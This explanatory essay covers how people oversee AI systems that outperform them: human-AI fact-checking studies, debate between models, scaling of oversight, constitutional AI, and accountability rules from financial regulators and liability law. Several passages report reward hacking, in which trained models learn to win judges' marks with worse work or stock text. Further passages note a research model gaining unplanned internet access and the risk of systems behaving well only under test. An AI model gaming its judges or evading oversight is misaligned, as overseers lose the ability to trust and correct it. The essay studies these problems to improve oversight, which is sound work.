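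The information a machine shows people seems to matter a great deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Alone, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent.

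The researchers therefore sent only the uncertain sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. People had improved a system that was more accurate than they were, which few other experiments have achieved. When the assistant also displayed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

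A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), is less encouraging. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. Three people voted on each item. Unaided, they were right on 62.5 percent of items and the AI was right on 65.3 percent, but the people and the AI made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78 percent.

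The researchers' help made those differences smaller. In one version, people saw three candidate answers from the AI in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the items that the AI got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Out of every 100 items, people without help corrected about 13 of the AI's errors, and people with help corrected about 7. A second version, which split each task into smaller questions, had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues didn't randomise the comparison, so something else may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop fits the fact-checking result, where people also saw the AI's answers and not just its evidence. This is a reason for the benefits office to give officials the page number and let them work out for themselves what is missing.

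### Two models argue before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers to a question, reading and rebutting each other's arguments. A person or a weaker model picks the winner, which receives the reward in training.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose one model argues that the office should refuse a claim because the claimant has too much in savings. The other replies that, according to page 23 of the file, half of the money belongs to the claimant's sister. The official only has to read page 23 to check this, rather than all 60 pages. If debaters can usually expose a false claim in this way, then models trained to win will learn to tell the truth.

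The assumption fails if the false claim is too hard to expose. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't show the judge the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have designed more elaborate forms of debate to reduce it. The assumption also fails if the judge doesn't recognise a good rebuttal or prefers a bad argument that sounds better.

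In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, and rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or lean on a first impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewrites moved judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric would probably have less effect. They also rewrote only one side's arguments at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters used these tactics.

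In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped much less when everyone had the same information. The strongest recent evidence with human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

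Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers, the wrong one half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance. Debate did better than one-sided advice, but 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. The debate group also began below 50 percent, so some of its gain could have come from judges who dropped a false belief and then guessed. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the case among themselves did not improve accuracy.

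Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace the human judge with a cheap model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, weaker AI judges assessed a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic puzzles, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and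 where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique may give most of the benefit of a debate with less computation.

### Does debate help in training?

Those experiments used debate to judge finished answers. In training, a model makes many thousands of attempts and can gradually learn what its judge gets wrong. It then earns higher marks for worse work, which researchers call reward hacking.

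Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using marks from a smaller, weaker model acting as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while the marks kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers.

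The two-point gain is small, but the absence of a decline is more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

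### When the overseer falls further behind

All of these methods have to work for a judge who is weaker than the system, and the gap is likely to grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures the gap with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from eleven games. The paper models a chain in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for a game of detecting liars, 10.0 percent for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4 percent for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

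These estimates come from simplified games and do not predict how any real system would perform. They suggest that the choice of method matters a lot, and that even the best of the four would fail about half the time at that distance. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that a weaker judge led to faster reward hacking in training, although an extra round of debate made up for it.

Some of the early optimism about using machines to help human judges may have rested on what the judges already knew. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an influential experiment in which people using a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. They concluded that the participants probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In their own two studies, simple aids gave no overall benefit. Reading arguments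 for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but online research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those were false.

### Writing rules instead of judging cases

People can also write down what makes a good answer and have a model judge answers against that standard. Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices supply the reward for further training. People review the results and revise the principles.

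*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes something similar for checking code. When there are too many changes to review, engineers would review the decisions and contracts that each change has to satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer. The paper offers this as an opinion and does not test it. It also argues that people should keep the right to make those decisions, even if an agent becomes better at predicting the results.

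At the benefits office, a principle might read: "A letter that refuses a claim must mention any other payment for which the file suggests the claimant may qualify." Officials could spend an afternoon discussing that sentence, though they could never do that for each letter. But a mistake in the principle could affect every refusal, whereas a reviewer who misreads a file spoils only one letter. If a marker applies "suggests" too broadly, for example, every refusal could list nine payments, eight of them irrelevant.

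The model may also learn to get high marks without following the rule. Kenton and colleagues' model did this in mathematics, where right and wrong are clear. A model that writes letters might learn to include a stock paragraph about other payments because it always gets full marks. Officials would notice only if they kept reading some of the letters.

### Which parts of a letter can a machine check?

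A benefits letter contains some parts that a simple program can check completely and others that need judgement:

| Part of the letter | What a machine can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts and deadlines | Recalculate them from the file | Make sure the formula matches the law and the data are right |
| Legal references | Confirm that the provision exists and is in force | Decide whether it applies to this claimant |
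| Reason for a refusal | Point to pages that seem to contradict it | Read those pages and weigh them |
| Missing payments | Compare the file with a list of all payments | Decide whether the claimant might qualify |
| Tone and clarity | Mark the draft against written rules | Revise the rules and read a sample |

Even the first row has the same weakness as a Lean proof. Suppose the law gives claimants 28 days to appeal from the day they receive the letter, and the program counts from the day the office prints it. Every letter would then pass the check even though its deadline was too early. An official has to compare the formula with the law, but only once for each version of the program.

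An AI critic would be most useful for finding missing payments. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 letters leave one out. The critic flags 200 letters, including 15 of the 20, and gives a page number for each. At two minutes per letter, the two reviewers can check all 200 in less than seven of their 16 hours. If they accept nine in ten of the correct remarks, they will fix 13 or 14 letters. If they read 160 letters at random without the critic, they would find one or two of the 20.

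The other 185 flags are false alarms. If the reviewers accepted these as often as the experts in the *EduPanel* study overlooked planted errors, about 100 letters a day would mention a payment the claimant can't get. The office would have to measure how often its reviewers accept false alarms, for example by planting false remarks among the real ones.

The reviewers would have just over nine hours left, enough to read 93 of the 1,800 letters that the critic didn't flag. Five of those 1,800 are faulty, so on any one day the reviewers have about a 23 percent chance of reading at least one. Over 12 working days the chance rises to about 96 percent, though they would still have to recognise the fault.

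## Who is responsible when nobody approves each decision?

With an AI critic's help, the two reviewers at the benefits office would look at 293 of the day's 2,000 letters. The other 1,707 would go out without anyone's approval. If one of those letters wrongly tells a claimant to repay money, the office can't name an official who approved it.

Process accountability means that named people or organisations are responsible for how a whole process performs, rather than for each output. They answer for the limits on the system, the tests it has to pass, the records, the handling of complaints and the power to shut it down. A dairy manager, for example, doesn't taste every yoghurt, but has to explain to the food inspector why the cold store was too warm or a recall took a week.

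### Five duties at the benefits office

The office could divide the work like this:

| Duty | Who answers for it | What would prove that they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which letters the system may send by itself | Head of the office | A dated list of permitted letters, and system settings that block all others |
| Testing: before launch and after every change | Manager of the service | The test letters, the planted errors, how many the checks caught, and the version of the model |
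| Records: what happened to each letter | Head of records | For any letter picked at random, the file as it stood that day, the draft and the result of each check |
| Complaints: correcting errors and finding similar ones | Complaints manager, who reports to the head of the office | A log of each complaint, the outcome, and the search for other letters with the same fault |
| Shutdown: stopping a faulty run | Duty official on a published rota | Results of unannounced drills, timed from the order to the last letter |

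A record is useful only if somebody who wasn't there can check it. If the record includes the test letters themselves, rather than only a signed note that testing is complete, an auditor can run them again and compare the results.

The faulty update makes the model treat monthly amounts as weekly ones. If the service manager let the update go live without repeating the tests, the manager answers for the wrong letters. If the manager did repeat them but the test letters contained no monthly amounts, the office has to ask whether a careful person would have included some, and a careful person plainly would have. If the alert worked but the duty official had to wait two hours for permission to stop the run, another 500 claimants got a wrong letter, at 250 letters an hour. The head of the office answers for those letters because the head decided who may stop a run.

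The head of the office also has to decide what error rate is acceptable. Even a one percent rate would mean accepting 5,000 wrong letters a year in an office that sends 500,000, which would be uncomfortable to sign off on. But reviewers who have 29 seconds per letter may well let as many errors through, without anyone having recorded or agreed to that number.

### What financial regulators have proposed

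Finance has gone furthest in deciding who is responsible, partly because its regulators held named managers responsible for complicated processes long before AI agents arrived. Agents are also spreading quickly in finance. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, cited by Seers for Reuters in June 2026, found that 52 percent of finance firms were already using them.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum in Portugal that month that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". In the speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she said that the existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". She did not specify what they would contain.

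In the speech, Breeden said that trading agents that react alike to the same trigger could make a market panic worse, and so raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. A shopping agent told to "refill my fridge" may make dozens of purchases on that one instruction, and the industry has yet to settle how the customer consents to each payment or who bears the loss when a payment is wrong.

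Seers described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), a committee of MPs had in January accused the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected that description in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

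The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, had reached a similar view of human approval three weeks before Breeden's speech. Its draft guidance of 10 June 2026 proposed a "menu" of 12 sound practices for boards and senior managers. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), four concern the organisation as a whole, such as board oversight and clear accountability. Six cover the life of an AI system, from assessing its risks to human oversight, and the other two deal with cyber and other technology risks. The practices are not binding, but the law firm Skadden says in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that it expects supervisors to draw on them.

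The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the tenth practice, on human oversight, distinguished six models and recommended "human-in-command" for agents. People would set the boundaries of what an agent may do and check that the safeguards work, without approving its individual decisions. As the number of agents grew, other AI systems would monitor them and alert a person when one went outside its limits. The firm and the people in charge would stay accountable even if machines did most of the monitoring.

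The FSB's reason was that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Suppose an agent needs 300 steps to process a loan application and gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 26 percent of applications will contain at least one error. A person who spent 20 seconds approving each step would need 100 minutes per application, probably longer than doing the work by hand.

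Under the draft, firms were still to define which actions need a person's consent, as well as which an agent must never take, and to give each agent a documented identity, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Without that identity, a bank that discovers an unauthorised payment may be unable to tell which of its agents made it, or which manager that agent belongs to.

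More than 100 organisations and individuals sent comments, including JPMorgan Chase, Visa and the campaign group Finance Watch. The trade associations were mostly content. In its July response, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed and asked for principles instead of prescriptive rules. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance (IIF) called the draft's account of benefits and risks "fair and balanced" and particularly welcomed the acknowledgement that not adopting AI can also create risks. Both groups represent firms that would have to pay for stricter controls.

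The consultancy MSP Advisory was much more critical, complaining that the draft describes the risks of agents precisely and then "governs them with the weakest tools available". It said the FSB repeatedly noticed that an old control no longer worked and responded by relaxing it. MSP Advisory wanted banks to design AI monitors that don't fail in the same cases as the agents they check. The criticism is good, but the remedy may be harder than it sounds, because even models from different families make many of the same mistakes.

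The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, made two changes that bear on responsibility. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and should oversee riskier uses more intensively. The triggers bring a person back into the loop, but only for selected actions. A bank might let an agent answer questions about a mortgage but require a person's approval before it changes the terms.

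The board also dropped its advice that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", saying that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Another good reason to drop it is that a bank can discipline an employee, who may fear losing a job or a reputation, but these pressures don't work on an agent. A manager who thinks of an agent as a member of staff may also start to blame it as if it were one.

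### Managers who answer personally

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators had trouble punishing senior bankers because decisions had passed through so many committees that nobody in particular had made them. Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, starting with banks in 2016, to prevent this from happening again.

Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine that manager or ban them from the industry. It must first prove that the manager didn't take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

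Under the SMCR, a manager doesn't have to do or approve everything personally. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* explains that the regime has always allowed delegation, outsourcing and complex technology, as long as the manager understands the risks and can show evidence of having managed them. The regime therefore suits AI agents better than a rule requiring someone to sign off each transaction.

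In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people could not get at their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. He had not written the software or carried out the transfer himself. A manager who accepts an AI developer's word that an agent is safe could be in much the same position.

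The case also shows the regime's weaknesses. The personal fine came five years after the failure, and such penalties are rare. The rules can also encourage managers to collect documents that will look reasonable later, even if the process is unsafe. A regulator would do well to ask for drills and repeatable tests like those at the benefits office, because they are harder to fake than signed assurances.

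British regulators have so far kept the regime as it is. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance found the current framework a strong foundation, though Freshfields (2026) notes that the review also expects the senior-manager rules to come under increasing pressure as AI starts to act for firms and their customers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using agents that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This makes clear who is responsible, but managers also need to know what counts as a reasonable step when an agent takes hundreds of actions on its own. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) offers examples of good and poor practice, and managers will probably learn more from the first enforcement case.

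### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to all industries. Organisations that follow it limit the risks in advance, for example by restricting which tools and data an agent can reach. They also make people "meaningfully accountable", add technical controls, and tell users enough to use the agent responsibly.

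The framework divides responsibility more finely than the British rules do. Senior decision-makers, the product team, the security team and users each have their own duties, and contracts should specify the duties of outside suppliers. People still approve certain actions, mainly those that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. Organisations should also check periodically whether the people giving approval catch problems, which few other frameworks require.

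In one respect, Singapore's approach is more practical than the FSB's June draft, because it covers the user and the supplier as well as the deployer. But the framework is voluntary and carries no penalty comparable to the fine Abarca received. It would help the head of the benefits office draw up the table of duties, but something else would have to give the people in the table a reason to take it seriously.

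### Gates and stops inside an AI company

Developers need process accountability too, because no person can approve each step of a training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the arrangements the company introduced after a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's staff now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The people responsible must also review and approve a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

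The benefits office could copy this. The model would first write drafts that nobody sends, then drafts that officials may use, and later send requests for payslips by itself. It would issue refusals last, if at all. Someone would sign off on each move to the next stage and record the evidence that convinced them. If many refusals later turned out to be wrong, the office could check who had approved that stage and on what evidence.

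OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the benefits office, two or three letters would go out in that time. But somebody has to notice the fault before giving the order, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A fast stop helps with faults that people detect quickly, but for the rest, an organisation gains far more by detecting them sooner.

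A company that both writes the safety case and decides whether it passes the gate has a financial interest in passing it, because a delayed model earns nothing. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which suggests that the gates hold some models back, but outsiders can't tell from this whether they hold back the right ones.

### Does responsibility vanish or land on the wrong person?

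Critics of process accountability worry that when no one approves a decision, no one will feel or be responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The makers of a machine that learns from experience can't fully predict what it will do, and Matthias argued that it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for its actions in the traditional way. Responsibility is even harder to assign with agents because many people contribute a little. The developer built a general model, a supplier adapted it, the ministry wrote the rules and the office switched it on, so each can truthfully say that the wrong letter was not their decision.

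The gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks. Nobody could predict this particular letter, but the head of the office could predict that some letters would be wrong, and chose to send them without review. We often hold people responsible for choices like that. A farmer whose bull gets through a broken fence is still to blame, even if nobody knew which way it would run.

Responsibility may also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after iced-up sensors made the autopilot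 disconnect. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that gave them little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them during an emergency.

In a more recent example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people who had put one person alone in a car with almost nothing to do and relied on that person to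 stay alert.

Defenders of process accountability reply that nominal reviewers are just the sort of people who end up in this position. At the benefits office, the records would show that a reviewer approved the letter that left out the hardship payment, but perhaps not that the reviewer had no file and only 29 seconds for each of the day's 1,000 letters. The person who set those conditions does not appear in the records. If the office abolishes the nominal approval, the inquiry has to start with whoever decided how to run the service.

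I find no good answer to that reply where review is only a formality.

It has less force when reviewers have the file, the time and the authority to refuse, because their approval is then a real decision that they can fairly answer for.

Process accountability can also create crumple zones one level above the reviewer. Suppose the manager of the service is responsible for testing but has no budget for it, and the supplier changes the model every fortnight. That manager is no better off than the reviewer with 29 seconds. Crootof and colleagues' conditions for holding a reviewer responsible (power, information, judgment and time) should therefore apply to everyone in the table of duties. The office could let anyone who lacks the means to carry out a duty refuse it in writing. The duty would then pass to the person who denied them the means.

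### What liability law says

Courts have been unsympathetic to organisations that blame their AI systems. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could claim a reduced fare after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer, even though nobody at Air Canada had approved it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

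A California law, AB 316, applies a similar principle. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defects in their products, including injury, even if they were not careless. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates under their control. Member states have to bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

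It is hard for an outsider to prove that an AI system was defective, so the directive lightens the burden of proof. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Poor records make it harder for developers to defend themselves, so they have a financial reason to keep good ones.

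However, the directive would do little for most claimants at the benefits office. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A purely financial loss, such as losing benefits because of a wrong letter, doesn't qualify on its own, and neither do discrimination or breaches of privacy. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A claimant who is wrongly refused benefits has to rely on national law about public bodies and, above all, on an appeal.

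### What can the affected person do?

The EU's data protection regulation provides safeguards for people who face significant decisions made by a machine alone. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the safeguards include the right to have a person step in, to put their side and to contest the result. Where a law permits it, as would be usual for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "alone" fairly broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing an automated credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. This partly addresses the criticism by Crootof and colleagues that the rule covered only the last step.

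A nominal reviewer can weaken these rights. The benefits office might argue that a person approved every refusal, so the machine did not decide alone and the special safeguards don't apply. European data protection authorities reject such token involvement, and the test in British law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". But a claimant has little way of knowing how long the reviewer spent on the letter. If the office admits that nobody reviewed the refusal, the claimant at least knows which rights apply.

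For an appeal to work, the decision letter has to give the real reason for the decision, disclose that an AI system took part, and name a person or team to contact. The official who hears the appeal needs the file and the power to change the result, and should not be the person responsible for the model's success figures. An office that is demanding money should normally wait until the appeal is over before collecting it. Michigan took money from people who had never seen the questionnaire, so for many of them a right of appeal came too late to prevent the damage.

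Customers of British financial firms can also take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. They complain to the firm first, and can go to the ombudsman if the firm's answer doesn't satisfy them or doesn't arrive within the time allowed, usually eight weeks. The ombudsman can order the firm to pay compensation, and the customer doesn't have to work out which manager, model or supplier caused the error.

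Appeals correct only the cases of people who appeal. If a fault affects 420 claimants in a month and one in ten appeals, 378 people still have the wrong result even if every appeal succeeds. To find them, the complaints manager has to treat the first successful appeal as a sign of a wider fault and search the records for every similar letter. That search may take an afternoon if the office has kept each letter's file, draft and model version, but it may be impossible without those records.

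## What would a wider system of experts, institutions and the public add?

The complaints manager can search for similar letters only after somebody recognises that one letter was wrong, and sometimes nobody at the benefits office can. An official may not have heard about last month's court ruling, and can't see that three other offices are having the same trouble with the same AI model. Ecosystem models of oversight spread the work over several organisations and kinds of expertise, so that somebody can notice such problems. Their proponents were mostly writing about algorithms in general, and several wrote before generative AI was widely used.

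### Questions for the public

Experts can't answer some questions about a benefits system. Suppose a benefits office can set its model to look for overpaid claims strictly or leniently. Under the strict setting, the office demands money from 50 people a day, five of whom owe nothing. Under the lenient setting, it demands money from 30, one of whom owes nothing. The lenient setting therefore results in four fewer false demands a day, but the office misses 16 more real overpayments. A statistician can supply these figures but can't say whether recovering 16 real debts justifies four false demands.

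In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argued that the public should settle trade-offs between conflicting interests. A human in the loop is enough when everyone wants the same thing, as when a pilot and passengers all want the plane to land safely. But when an algorithm steers millions of cars, a design that protects passengers better may put pedestrians at greater risk. Rahwan therefore adds a social contract to the human in the loop, under which people must agree on which values take priority, who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

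Under this model, the public can change a system's aims and limits, which a reviewer can't, but it has no say over individual outputs. People express their wishes through elections, polls, campaign groups and the press, and engineers turn those wishes into something they can measure. Journalists, professional auditors and monitoring programs then check whether the system complies. Rahwan wants them to judge the system by its behaviour, since the source code of a learning system reveals little, and to keep checking it in real use. A system might behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

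The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that ordinary people can't know enough about every policy question to decide it. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts can't dictate what a society should value. That seems right, but Rahwan's own research suggests that the public might choose to discriminate. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked players whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash, and had collected over 30 million decisions by mid-2017. The results, published in 2018, showed a strong preference for sparing the young over the old, although a German government commission had already ruled out choosing by age. The players were volunteers, not a representative sample, but a representative sample might well have agreed with them. Some institution therefore needs the authority to refuse if the public votes to discriminate.

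### What happened when developers asked

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for training a chatbot. Participants in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers kept statements that drew support from both main opinion groups, edited them into principles and trained a model on them.

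About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's list did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and it showed less bias across nine social categories. In 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

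The method selects statements that people agree on. The researchers left out a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities because it divided the two groups. This is a reasonable way to produce a list that few people object to, but it excludes the kind of dispute that Rahwan wanted the public to settle. It would probably have excluded the choice between the strict and the lenient setting too.

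In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected some. This gave public opinion a clear route into a model's rules, which many consultations lack. But OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions, so the participants' role was largely advisory.

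One answer to Lippmann is to let people learn about a question before they decide. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants first read briefing material and put questions to experts. The effect on Meta's products is hard to trace.

Taiwan's government got a more tangible result. In 2024, its digital ministry invited 447 citizens to discuss online scams, including advertisements with AI-made fakes of celebrities. They strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers. The ministry could draft the bill itself, and a law passed that summer requires the verification. However, the consultation was about advertising rather than a model's rules, and the law might have passed without it.

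A citizens' panel would suit the benefits office's choice of setting, because the figures fit on one page and members have only one question to answer. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen members preferred the lenient setting, support in the whole population could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. I would let elected officials make the final decision after seeing the panel's result.

### Layers around the reviewer

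Most faults don't require a public vote. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) divides 15 practices equally among three levels. Software teams keep records and test for bias. Managers run review boards and collect reports of failures and near misses. At the industry level, regulators, accounting firms, insurers, campaign groups and professional bodies provide independent oversight. Later versions add government as a fourth level.

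Each of these parties can change something that a reviewer can't. Engineers can change the software, and managers can change the working conditions. In Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman suggested that insurers could set conditions for covering an AI system, much as they have long required buildings to follow fire codes. The reports of near misses would probably help the benefits office most. If a reviewer stops a false demand just before the evening post, no harm is done, so normally nobody records it. Aviation has a public system for reporting such events, which lets airlines learn from each other's near misses.

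*An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) places the human in the loop within an organisation, which is itself part of an ecosystem of organisations and of society. The framework builds on a study from around 1950, in which Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth found that new machinery in British coal mines had disrupted how miners worked together and damaged morale. The lesson for managers was to design the technology and the work together.

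The ecosystem level is the most useful addition, because systems that each work well can do harm together. Suppose the benefits office replaces one payment with another of the same size, and its model correctly writes to the claimant that the first award has ended. An AI agent at the city's housing department reads a copy of the letter and stops the claimant's rent subsidy. Both offices can test their own systems and find nothing wrong. To prevent this, someone needs authority over the messages that pass between the systems.

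Xu and Gao don't specify whom an official would contact about the rent subsidy. They call the framework a starting point, acknowledge that its design principles still need validation, and leave open whether to begin at the top or the bottom.

### Evidence before adoption

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, starts before an agency adopts a system. Green argues that human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable without fixing them. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences. Green thinks the court should have examined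 the program more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

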